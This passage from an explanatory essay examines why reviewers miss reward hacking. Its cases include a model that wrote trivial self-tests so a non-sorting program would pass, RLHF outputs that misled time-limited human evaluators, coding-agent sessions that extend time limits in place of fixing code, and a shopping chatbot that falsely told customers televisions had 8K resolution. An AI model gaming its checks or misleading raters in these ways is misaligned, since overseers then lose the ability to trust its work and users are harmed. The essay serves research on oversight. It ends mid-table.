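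At first the tests were narrow but usually correct, and the programs had obvious mistakes. After 300 to 400 training steps the programs were better. One problem asked for a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a string, and the model wrote one that worked. But nine of the model's ten test inputs were single words and the other was empty, so a program that couldn't handle sentences could have done just as well.

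The hack was blatant by about 500 training steps. When asked to sort a list of numbers, the model wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned any list unchanged, so it passed all ten tests, which were legitimate and correct. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the model settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always gave the same answer.

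Neither step would have gained much without the other, because a proper sorting program would also have passed the trivial tests, and a program that doesn't sort would have failed reasonable tests. Ordinary training raised the measured reward, but the resulting programs did badly on the separate tests.

Farquhar and colleagues propose an alternative, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which trains each step only on its own reward. If r₁ is the reward for the tests and r₂ the reward for the program, ordinary training optimises the tests for r₁ + r₂, while MONA optimises them for r₁ alone. Under MONA, the model therefore gains nothing by making its tests easy to pass. With the same rewards, MONA produced a lower measured score than ordinary training but a higher score on the separate tests. On the sorting problem, the model trained with MONA sorted the list.

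This experiment doesn't show that people would have missed the hack, because no people reviewed the tests. Anyone who read ten identical tests would have seen the problem. The scoring model accepted the duplicates because its instructions covered only whether each test was legitimate and correct.

A person would probably have found the earlier stage harder to check. Nine different words, most of them paired with the right answer, look like a reasonable set of tests, and the reviewer has to notice that none is a sentence. The gap is much easier to see beside the tests from the model trained with MONA, which included sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the narrower tests may have been a first sign of hacking, before it showed clearly in the training curves.

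### What MONA gives up

A system trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained normally, because it doesn't maximise the total. It can't learn to set up a later success unless whoever provides the reward sees why the early step is useful, so it won't learn excellent strategies that its overseers don't understand. For longer plans, MONA therefore adds an approval reward, which reflects how useful an action seems likely to be. That judgement must not depend on what happens afterwards, or the incentive to hack returns. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to catch hacks and correct the reward.

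MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In some runs the model wrote a long chain of if-statements that matched each test input to its expected output. This hack takes only one step, and it worked until the penalty for long programs outweighed the reward it gained.

Good approval may be hard to supply. In the camera gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that the data they released show reward hacking in 91.5 percent of cases with ordinary training and none with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with predictions from a trained classifier. The agent in the best run still never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, while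 the original experiment had about a million, so much of the shortfall may come from too little training.

Even with perfect approval, somebody has to be able to judge each step, and removing the incentive to plan ahead doesn't shorten what the reviewer has to read. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately, and acknowledge that a very long single step is also hard to evaluate.

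### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by testing how well people judge single outputs. In RLHF, a language model learns to produce outputs that score highly with a reward model trained on people's ratings. If the ratings favour answers that merely look right, the training will too.

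One task came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The language model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other task came from APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

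The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF. On QuALITY they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. On APPS they used a simple automatic reward for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| | Judgements that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
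|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model, and by 18.3 points on APPS. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than random guessing.

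The evaluators kept up their effort after training. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540). Wen and colleagues found that those programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the logic. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

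### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut the QuALITY passages so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model didn't have enough information to find the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. Under these conditions, training could teach the model to write convincing answers but not to find correct ones.

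When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The shortened passages alone therefore can't explain that pattern.

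Chandna and colleagues corrected only the QuALITY experiment that used the general reward model. On APPS, they found that the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't rerun the training. They also didn't repeat the human evaluations. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

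*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). This supports the idea that training on ratings can reward misleading language, but the paper didn't measure whether people with a time limit could catch wrong answers.

The criticism weakens the claim about RLHF more than it weakens the figures on human judgement, because people accepted the misleading outputs, whatever made them misleading. The figures from before RLHF are probably more useful here. Even then, evaluators accepted 30 to 47 percent of the wrong outputs in the comparison. But the comparison covered questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which are probably harder than average, so the rates may not apply to wrong answers in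 general.

### Reading whole coding sessions

Agents now work through tasks in many steps, and the record of a coding session includes conversation, commands, files and test results. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a collection of 517 sessions between a user and a coding agent, 268 with reward hacks and 249 without. The sessions range from 14 to 49 turns and average about 26.

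Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these synthetic sessions from instructions that named a type of hack and asked for a realistic example, subtle enough that a reader would have to look at several turns to spot it. In one, the agent extends a time limit instead of speeding up slow code.

Three software engineers then independently read the sessions and judged whether each one was realistic, whether it contained a hack and of what type, and how hard it was to tell. They rated difficulty from 1 (under five minutes) through 3 (about 15 minutes) to 5 (more than an hour, or needing knowledge the engineer lacked), and the average was 2.5. Their agreement on whether a session contained a hack was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

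Deshpande and colleagues report that people performed strongly, but this is weak evidence of how often people miss hacks. The benchmark's correct answers came from the engineers' judgements, so a human score on it partly measures how much people agree with one another. The selection of sessions also favoured hacks that people can see. An automatic check for realism and detectability narrowed the pool before the engineers saw it. The engineers then rejected about 19 percent of the remaining sessions, and the researchers removed those on which the engineers disagreed strongly. A hack that fooled all three engineers would have had little chance of being included as a hack.

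The best language model tested, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of only 45 percent when it read one session at a time. This rate is an F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed a large share of the hacks. These were leading models in January 2026, but stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures don't show how well an AI reviewer can do now.

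When the models had detected a hack, they were much better at identifying its type if it was syntactic than if it was semantic. Syntactic hacks exploit the mechanics of the evaluation, for example by deleting a failing test or writing a program that recognises particular test inputs. Semantic hacks satisfy the wording of a request but defeat its purpose, for example by padding code with comments so that it looks well documented. The models' scores for identifying the type ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95 for syntactic hacks and from 0 to 0.4 for semantic ones.

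Deshpande and colleagues say people did well on both. That may be partly because the engineers rejected more examples of subjective types, such as needlessly complicated solutions, which left those that people could agree on. Still, the distinction makes sense for human reviewers, because a deleted test leaves a visible change in a file, while recognising a semantic hack requires the reviewer to know what the user wanted and keep it in mind while reading.

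The user's reaction can mislead a reviewer too. In some sessions the user accepted the hacked solution, and the models often treated this as evidence that nothing was wrong. A person reading a long session might well do the same, since relying on the user's verdict saves a lot of checking.

### Length or time?

People miss errors in short documents as well. In a 1999 experiment, Raymond Panko asked students to look for errors planted in a small spreadsheet. Students working alone found 63 percent of them, and groups of three found 83 percent.

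Attention also declines over time. In a classic experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report when it made an occasional double jump. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. The jumps didn't become any harder to see. Reading code is less monotonous than watching a dial, and a reviewer can pause or go back, so the decline may be smaller. (Mackworth's signals were also infrequent, and people often miss rare targets even in short searches.)

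A longer record can therefore make failures harder to spot in two ways. If the reviewer's total time is fixed, each page gets less of it. If the time per page is fixed, the reviewer works for longer, and attention may fade. Researchers could separate these effects by giving people short and long records, fixing the total time for some and the time per page for others, but none of these experiments did that.

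On QuALITY, the time limit alone could account for many of the mistakes. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words. At 240 words per minute, a fairly typical reading speed, someone could read about 700 of them in three minutes, or less than a fifth, even without spending any time on the question or the argument. People could understand the passages when they had enough time, since groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. However, those groups didn't have a language model arguing for the wrong answer.

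Length is a less likely explanation for the programming results. A program of 384 tokens is a few dozen lines at most, and the evaluators had time to read it more than once. They still accepted 30 percent of the faulty programs before training and 48 percent after it. They used more than nine of their ten minutes, so extra time might have helped. But even a short program can be hard to judge if the problem is difficult and the code is tangled.

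In TRACE, having more to read helped GPT-5.2, whose detection rate rose from 45 to 63 percent when it saw several sessions at once instead of one. Deshpande and colleagues found that most of the improvement in naming the type of hack came from going from one session to five, with smaller gains from five to ten. Models also did better when more of the sessions in a group were clean, perhaps because clean sessions show what the suspicious one should have looked like. It is unclear whether people would benefit in the same way, because a reviewer with a fixed ten minutes would have only one minute for each of ten sessions.

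Time per item is therefore the better-supported explanation, at least for QuALITY. Length probably adds some difficulty of its own, because reviewers get tired and have to connect steps that are far apart, but none of these experiments measures how much.

In practice the two are hard to separate because reviewers' time is limited. At ten minutes per session, which fits the engineers' difficulty ratings, one person would need about 86 hours to read all of TRACE. Reading 10,000 sessions would take nearly 1,700 hours, so most reviewers would read only a sample. The separate tests in the MONA experiment exposed the bad programs without anyone having to read them, but only because a computer can immediately check whether a list has been sorted correctly.

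## Consequences that arrive after the judgement

Extra reading time doesn't help a reviewer if the decisive fact isn't available yet. A person who asks an online shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution can read the answer in half a minute and rate it immediately, but can't tell whether the advice was good until the television arrives a week later.

Delay is the time between when someone rates a behaviour and when its outcome can be known. It is separate from the horizon. A chatbot that answers one question has a horizon of one step, but the delay here is a week. An agent in Hungry Thirsty has a horizon of 200 steps, but someone who watches the whole run faces no delay, because by the end they can see whether the agent has eaten. Delay also depends on when the designers collect ratings. If they ask the customer after the television arrives, there is no delay, even though the task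 is the same.

Delayed consequences make a misspecified reward harder to spot when the reviewer can't predict them, and harder still when the behaviour under review influences the reviewer's prediction. A delay can be harmless if the outcome is predictable. For example, someone who sees a robot knock a glass off a table doesn't need to wait for it to land before judging the action.

### Foresight and hindsight

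Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give this influence a precise form. They start from the user's utility, which is the discounted sum of rewards the user experiences after the conversation with the AI system ends, as they act on its advice and live with the results. Two averages of that utility matter:

- The foresight value is the utility the user expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
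- The hindsight value is the utility a world model expects. A world model is a program that predicts what will happen, and this one can make its prediction without seeing the conversation.

An immediate rating reflects the foresight value, which is how good the user expects the outcome to be. Those expectations come partly from the system's own output, so the system can get a higher rating by raising them without improving the outcome.

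In one of Liang and colleagues' test cases, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two of them did. The paper scores a purchase −1 if it doesn't meet the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer buys nothing. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1. Suppose the customer is 90 percent sure that the chatbot is right (an invented figure) and picks the cheaper of the two. The foresight value, which is the score the customer expects when rating the chatbot, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. After an honest answer the customer would buy nothing and score 0. The false answer therefore gets the better rating, even though the purchase actually scores −1, which is worse than buying nothing.

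Training favours the answers that raise customers' expectations, so customers' prediction errors don't cancel out over thousands of ratings. Most of the errors would cancel, and they would do less damage, if customers guessed too high as often as too low whatever the chatbot told them.

In simulations where a larger language model played the customer, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. The simulated customers were told to give the top rating only for clear, accurate information, but they could not check whether the information was accurate.

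### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on people, both versions of the language model Llama-3-8B. One was trained on immediate ratings, as in ordinary RLHF. The other was trained with their own method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in which the rater sees a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving a rating.

The study had 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each scenario. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products with their features hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the required feature or the price, and then bought something or left. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep the product or return it, which the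 researchers used to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most to anyone who relies on ratings. Before people knew the outcome, their ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance for groups of 100. A company choosing between the chatbots on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Once people knew what they had bought, the difference was more than one point.

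Immediate ratings also didn't help identify which conversations had gone wrong for the chatbot trained on them, because they had no significant correlation with true utility. They did correlate significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, presumably because customers who feel well informed by an honest chatbot usually are well informed.

### A delay of five minutes

The outcome in this study arrived within minutes. Half the participants finished the session in under five minutes, and nobody waited for a delivery. Liang and colleagues didn't vary the delay, so the study can't show whether a month's delay hides more than a day's. It also leaves out what happens during a real delay, when people forget what the chatbot told them and other things affect their satisfaction.

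A deeper problem with attributing the result to delay is that whether a television has 8K resolution is already settled when the customer talks to the chatbot. A participant with the product sheet could have given an accurate rating immediately. The researchers distinguish their problem from partial observation, where a reviewer can't see part of what the system does, but their experiment uses a hidden fact in place of a future outcome. A better test of delay would use outcomes that nobody could look up beforehand, such as whether a course leads to a job.

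The participants were also paid $1.10 to imagine they had bought something and say how satisfied they were as customers. A reviewer looking for false claims might have been more suspicious. The 100 people who rated each chatbot saw answers written in advance for only ten scenarios, so the result is less certain than the number of participants suggests.

The training used ratings from a language model in place of people, which raises the separate question of whether its ratings match people's. The researchers checked this by showing each of ten scenarios to 30 people, and the model agreed with the majority on all ten. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it on all ten in about one such test in 18.

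None of this undermines the narrower finding that people rated a misleading adviser and a mostly honest one the same until they saw the results.

### A crafting table that didn't exist

The customer in the shop learned the outcome from a single message, but outcomes can also emerge gradually, as something that fails to happen. Dharna and colleagues recount a case from OpenAI, where researchers trained an agent to play the video game Minecraft using the same screen, mouse and keyboard as a person. The agent first learned to imitate videos of human players, then practised by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining particular items.

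Minecraft players need some items to make others. A player gathers wood, makes a crafting table, uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe, and uses the pickaxe to mine materials for better tools. But because of a glitch, if a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The player loses no materials and can't use the item, but the reward function counted it as obtained.

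The agent learned to collect rewards for phantom items. Without a real crafting table, it couldn't make a pickaxe. The researchers suspected this was the main reason it never learned even the steps leading up to one.

At the moment of the reward, a phantom table and a real one both show up in the inventory. A careful reviewer could check whether any wood had gone, but otherwise the first sign of trouble is the missing pickaxe. That sign is ambiguous. Minecraft is hard, and an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns any reward at all, so a missing pickaxe could simply mean that it needs more practice. (The anecdote doesn't establish how long the error went unnoticed, or whether a person watching the inventory would have caught it.)

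The delayed loss did affect training in some circumstances. An agent first trained to imitate only the opening minutes of human games, when players reliably make tables and simple tools, didn't exploit the glitch. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can reach the valuable items often enough, exploiting the phantom table is no longer worthwhile, because the agent forfeits the rewards for later items in the chain. A long horizon helps here because the algorithm can weigh the later loss against the early gain. MONA trains each step only on its own reward, so it would ignore the later loss, and the designers would need an overseer who noticed that the wood was still there.

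### Blaming the customers

When an outcome becomes visible, someone still has to trace it to its cause. People find this hard even when they caused the outcome themselves. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used the beer distribution game, a board game that business schools use to teach management, to study this difficulty.

Four players on a team run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week they ship beer to the next business down the chain and order more from the next one up. Orders and shipments take several weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case on backorder costs a dollar. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players aren't supposed to talk to one another. In Sterman's games, each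 player put a dollar into a pot, which went to the team with the lowest costs.

Sterman collected 48 games and analysed the 11 with reliable records, played by 44 students and executives. The players' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that had well-chosen settings and used only information the players had. The discarded games tended to have slightly higher costs, so average costs across all 48 would probably have been higher.

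Most of the trouble came from players neglecting beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman estimated that they took only about a third of it into account when deciding what to order next, and that only five of the 44 took account of more than two-thirds. One factory manager ignored it altogether and ordered two-thirds of the shortfall every week, although the beer took three weeks to arrive. Even with a constant shortfall, the manager would have ordered twice what was needed before the first delivery. The factory's orders climbed from 4 cases a week to 50, and its stock later reached 69 cases, when there was hardly any demand for them.

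After the game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had bought each week. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then dropped sharply. Actual purchases rose once, to eight cases, and stayed there. The players' own orders had produced the wave, but most blamed the customers, and some didn't believe the real figures. When he asked how they could do better, many suggested forecasting demand more accurately.

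The late outcome met two of the three conditions for detection, exposure and visibility. The players saw their stock pile up, and their own record sheets listed every order, but they failed at the third condition, recognition. Sterman concluded that showing people outcomes may not be enough, because a mistaken idea of the cause directs their attention away from the real one.

Designers who adjust a reward function by trial and error could make a similar mistake. A team might change a weight, see no improvement because the effect takes a month, and change it again. When both changes take effect together, the team may well blame the users. The parallel is only suggestive, since Sterman's players managed stock and had no reward function to inspect.

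### Is it the delay?

The beer game can't isolate the effect of delay, because every version Sterman analysed included a delay. The players also had to cope with three other people's decisions and with a stock that accumulates, and many people misjudge accumulation even without a delay.

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied the delay directly. Nine MIT students completed the experiment, in which they set a company's production for 30 rounds while trying to keep its inventory on target. Their production decisions also affected sales, either weakly or strongly, and either at once or after two or four rounds. The students performed worse when the effect on sales was stronger, but the length of the delay made no detectable difference.

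That result is only weak evidence against the view that delay is always harmful, because nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Diehl also told the students before each trial how long the delay would be and how strong the effect on sales was. A reviewer of an AI system seldom knows when the consequences will arrive or what they will be.

Later experiments found that delay did harm performance. Diehl and Sterman (1995) reported this in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*. *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity* describes another stock management game, in which scores fell when the researchers introduced a delay and fell further when they lengthened it. Stronger feedback improved scores in that game, although it had hurt performance in Diehl and Sterman's experiment. Delay probably does make a system harder to manage, but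 the results are so inconsistent that how much harder must depend on details of the task that nobody has identified.

Practice may not solve the problem either. Diehl's students improved over their 13 trials. But in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people repeatedly managed a new product in a simulated market, and experience didn't reduce the harm done by complicated feedback. They still performed far below what was possible, even though they saw the result of each attempt.

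### Waiting for the outcome, or simulating it

Designers could collect ratings later, after the consequences have arrived. This might be practical for a television, because customers can all wait at the same time, so 10,000 ratings need not take longer than one. But a chatbot's answers change as it trains, and the new answers need new ratings. Ten rounds of training with a month's wait in each would take ten months, and meanwhile thousands of customers might buy the wrong television. Liang and colleagues mention both the practical and the ethical difficulty of exposing people to real consequences to get their feedback.

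It's also unclear when to stop waiting. The researchers prove that if a rater sees the first N steps after the conversation, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, getting this error below 0.1 takes 50 steps when γ is 0.9, but 756 steps when γ is 0.99. The more the distant future matters, the longer the wait. The proof also assumes that raters know how good each step was for them. In practice, a long wait gives unrelated events time to affect the rating. If those events double the spread of the ratings, a reviewer needs four times as many to detect the same difference.

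Simulating the consequences avoids the wait for them. For RLHS, generating all the comparisons took a little over two days of computing. The simulation didn't have to be very good. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, the average utility after training fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

But these outcomes were easy to simulate correctly, because the simulator only had to determine whether a product met a requirement, in a shop whose products the researchers had generated themselves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture a long chain of causes and effects. For advice about a career or a medical treatment, the simulated outcome would be a prediction that might be poor.

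An agent can also learn to exploit errors in a simulation. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting and made fireballs fizzle out as they formed. This worked only in the imitation. The agent could access the imitation's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

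RLHS has some protection against this because the world model can predict outcomes without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot's claims can't make those predictions more favourable. But the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. If the world model wrongly assumed that every television over $1,500 had 8K resolution, a chatbot could earn high ratings by steering customers towards expensive ones. The reviewers would see a satisfied customer in every simulated outcome and have no reason to object.

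People who see the true outcome of a choice still don't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $770 and one at $950. A chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model would do. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so there was no sign that they had overpaid by $180. The researchers' formula scores the purchase at 770/950, or about 0.81. The rater in that training saw only what happened with the chosen product. Raters who saw the features of every product could have caught the mistake, but outside a simulation customers don't buy all three dishwashers to compare them.

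Judging later can also bring back the incentive to interfere with later checks, an incentive MONA is meant to remove. Ratings based on outcomes are the safer choice where the system can't tamper with the evidence, as when customers can see for themselves whether the racks move. If the same chatbot also handled complaints and could persuade customers that fixed racks were adjustable, the second rating would be no more trustworthy than the first.

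## Large state spaces and situations nobody has inspected

People who wait for an outcome before rating a system learn only about the situations that came up. A shop could collect 10,000 ratings after delivery and still learn nothing about how its chatbot handles refunds if none of those customers asked for one.

The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary. A house with ten features that each take two values (a door is open or shut, a child is home or out) can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. A reviewer who spent a minute on each could check them all in about 17 hours. With twenty such features there are 1,048,576 situations, which would take about two years without a break. So designers check a reward function in the situations they imagine or sample, and assume it works in the others. This coverage problem lowers exposure, because a reviewer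 can't notice an error in a situation nobody has looked at.

An uninspected situation is different from a rare event. Suppose a cleaning robot does something harmful every time it enters a garage, but nobody has tested it in one. Another 10,000 runs in the kitchen will never reveal the error. If the robot instead misbehaves in the kitchen once in 10,000 runs on average, those same runs have a 63 percent chance of revealing the error.

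### A terrain missing from the training map

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is programming a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She never thought about lava and gave it no penalty, so when the robot meets lava, it drives straight through.

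Alice could have checked her work carefully and found nothing wrong, because her reward function has a sensible number for every terrain she considered and the robot behaves well on every map she tried. A reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps.

Inverse reward design builds on this last fact. It treats the written reward function as evidence about the true objective, and only as evidence about the environments the designer had in mind. The central assumption is that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

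P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β reflects how good the designer is at choosing a reward that makes V high. If β is 0, the designer picks a reward function at random. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer, from the reward function it received, which true rewards Alice might have had in mind.

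As an invented example, suppose the true reward for a square of lava could be −10, 0 or +10, and the robot initially assigns each value a probability of one third. The training map has no lava, so V is the same for all three values and the written reward function gives no evidence for favouring any of them. The probabilities therefore stay at one third. The robot does learn a lot about grass, because a reward function with the wrong number for grass would probably have led to bad routes on the training map.

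A robot that knows it is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava and saves two steps, worth a point each. The three possible rewards for lava average 0, so a robot that maximises the average takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The direct route could leave it 8 points worse off, so it goes round the lava.

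"Inverse Reward Design" tested robots on simulated maps with a terrain that was missing from the training maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and on the test maps 5 percent of the squares were lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The cautious robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised.

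The method did worse when the robot could not read the terrain directly and Alice's reward function relied on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and targets. The classifier had to put lava into one of those three categories, and there was a fair chance it would label at least one lava square as a target.

No human designers took part in these experiments, so they show only that the method works if people make the kind of errors it assumes. The method also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. If lava were really worth +10, the detour would earn the robot 12 fewer points. Alice also doesn't find out what she forgot, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that a robot could use its uncertainty to ask her.

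### Easy maps let wrong rewards pass

Testing a reward function in more situations can expose its flaws, but some situations reveal much more than others. In Hungry Thirsty, many reward functions that worked when the food was next to the water failed when the two were far apart.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan measured this more directly. They recruited 80 people online and showed them maps with the correct route drawn in. The participants moved sliders to set the reward for each type of terrain until the robot took that route. The researchers had calculated how many reward functions would produce the correct route on each map, and how many would do so on all five maps in a set.

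People finished faster when more reward functions worked on all five maps. But they also ended up with worse reward functions, which lost more of the true reward on 100 new maps. The results were worst when many reward functions worked on each map and many worked on the whole set. A map that is easy to get right rules out few mistakes, so passing it says little about what will happen elsewhere. (The evidence is limited, because the researchers drew only one set of maps for each of four combinations, and the sets may have differed in other ways.)

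Writing one reward function for several maps is also hard because a change that fixes behavior on one map can break it on another. In two further experiments, with 30 and 60 participants, Ratner and colleagues let people write a separate reward function for each environment and combined the results using inverse reward design. This took about half as long as writing one reward function for all the environments, and the combined reward lost about 70 percent less in new environments.

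### Fourteen experts and a merging car

If some scenes reveal more than others, a program might be able to pick out the more revealing ones. He and Dragan (2021) tried this in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* with a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway. The road has only two other cars and two traffic cones, but varying where they start gave 274,000 scenes for testing the reward function. At a minute per scene, someone working full time would need more than two years to watch them all.

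The designer writes a reward function that works in the first scene by setting weights on six features, such as speed, lane position and distance from other cars. As in inverse reward design, the program treats this function as evidence about the true one, and keeps a sample of 500 reward functions that might be the true one. It then considers 64 candidate scenes and picks the one where the designer's next revision should narrow down the possibilities most. A scene in which all 500 reward functions lead to the same driving is useless for this, however busy the road is. The designer revises the reward function, and the program picks another scene.

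Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution tried the method. They had ten minutes to get used to the features and then designed rewards over four rounds. For comparison, they also worked with random scenes and with the scenes that looked hardest, meaning those where the cars and cones were closest.

The true objective was unknown, so He and Dragan checked the finished reward functions against seven rules. The car broke a rule if it drove too fast or too slowly, accelerated or steered too hard, hit a car, hit an obstacle, left the road, or entered the wrong lane. They counted violations at every time step in scenes the experts had not worked on. The reward functions written with the program's help led to the fewest violations on average.

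The scenes that looked hardest were often poor tests, because they tended to resemble one another and the experts' earlier reward functions had usually handled the difficulty already. One scene the program itself chose was a nearly empty road with two other cars, and the car crashed there.

Experts also watched and rated the car's behaviour in the proposed scenes. They gave some of the worst ratings to scenes in which the car broke none of the seven rules, including several where it narrowly avoided a collision. So they could recognise bad driving that an automatic check would have passed, but they had lacked the right scenes to look at. This is good evidence that lack of exposure was the main obstacle here, though a near miss on a highway is easier to recognise than many other errors.

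The violation counts are a weaker measure than they seem because a reward function that produces frequent near misses could still get a perfect score. The experiment also didn't compare the program with experts choosing their own scenes, as they normally would. And the program can only choose from the scenes it has. According to He and Dragan, the method works best when the development scenes include everything the car will meet after deployment. If Alice had used it with maps of only dirt and grass, it couldn't have shown her any other terrain.

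A newer approach is to ask about outcomes directly, so nobody has to find a situation that produces them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, describe each imagined trajectory only by its totals on a few features. A question about pandemic policy might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under lighter rules. The two options differ in at most two features, to make them easier to judge, and no system needs to have produced either one. Reward functions learned this way ranked real trajectories more accurately than reward functions a language model wrote from a description of the task.

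This replaces an enormous number of states with a handful of totals. However, the answers in the experiments came from a known reward function or a language model, so the experiments don't show how well people can answer such questions. The list of features came from a conversation between two language models, and if it omits a feature such as lava, no question will cover that feature.

### Errors that appear only in stronger systems

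The situations a reviewer sees also depend on the system that is acting, because a stronger system may exploit an error that a weaker one left alone. Pan and colleagues studied this by training neural networks of different sizes on each of their nine misspecified rewards and measuring the true reward separately. The largest network for each reward was between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

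| Environment | Fault in the reward function | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, sharply |
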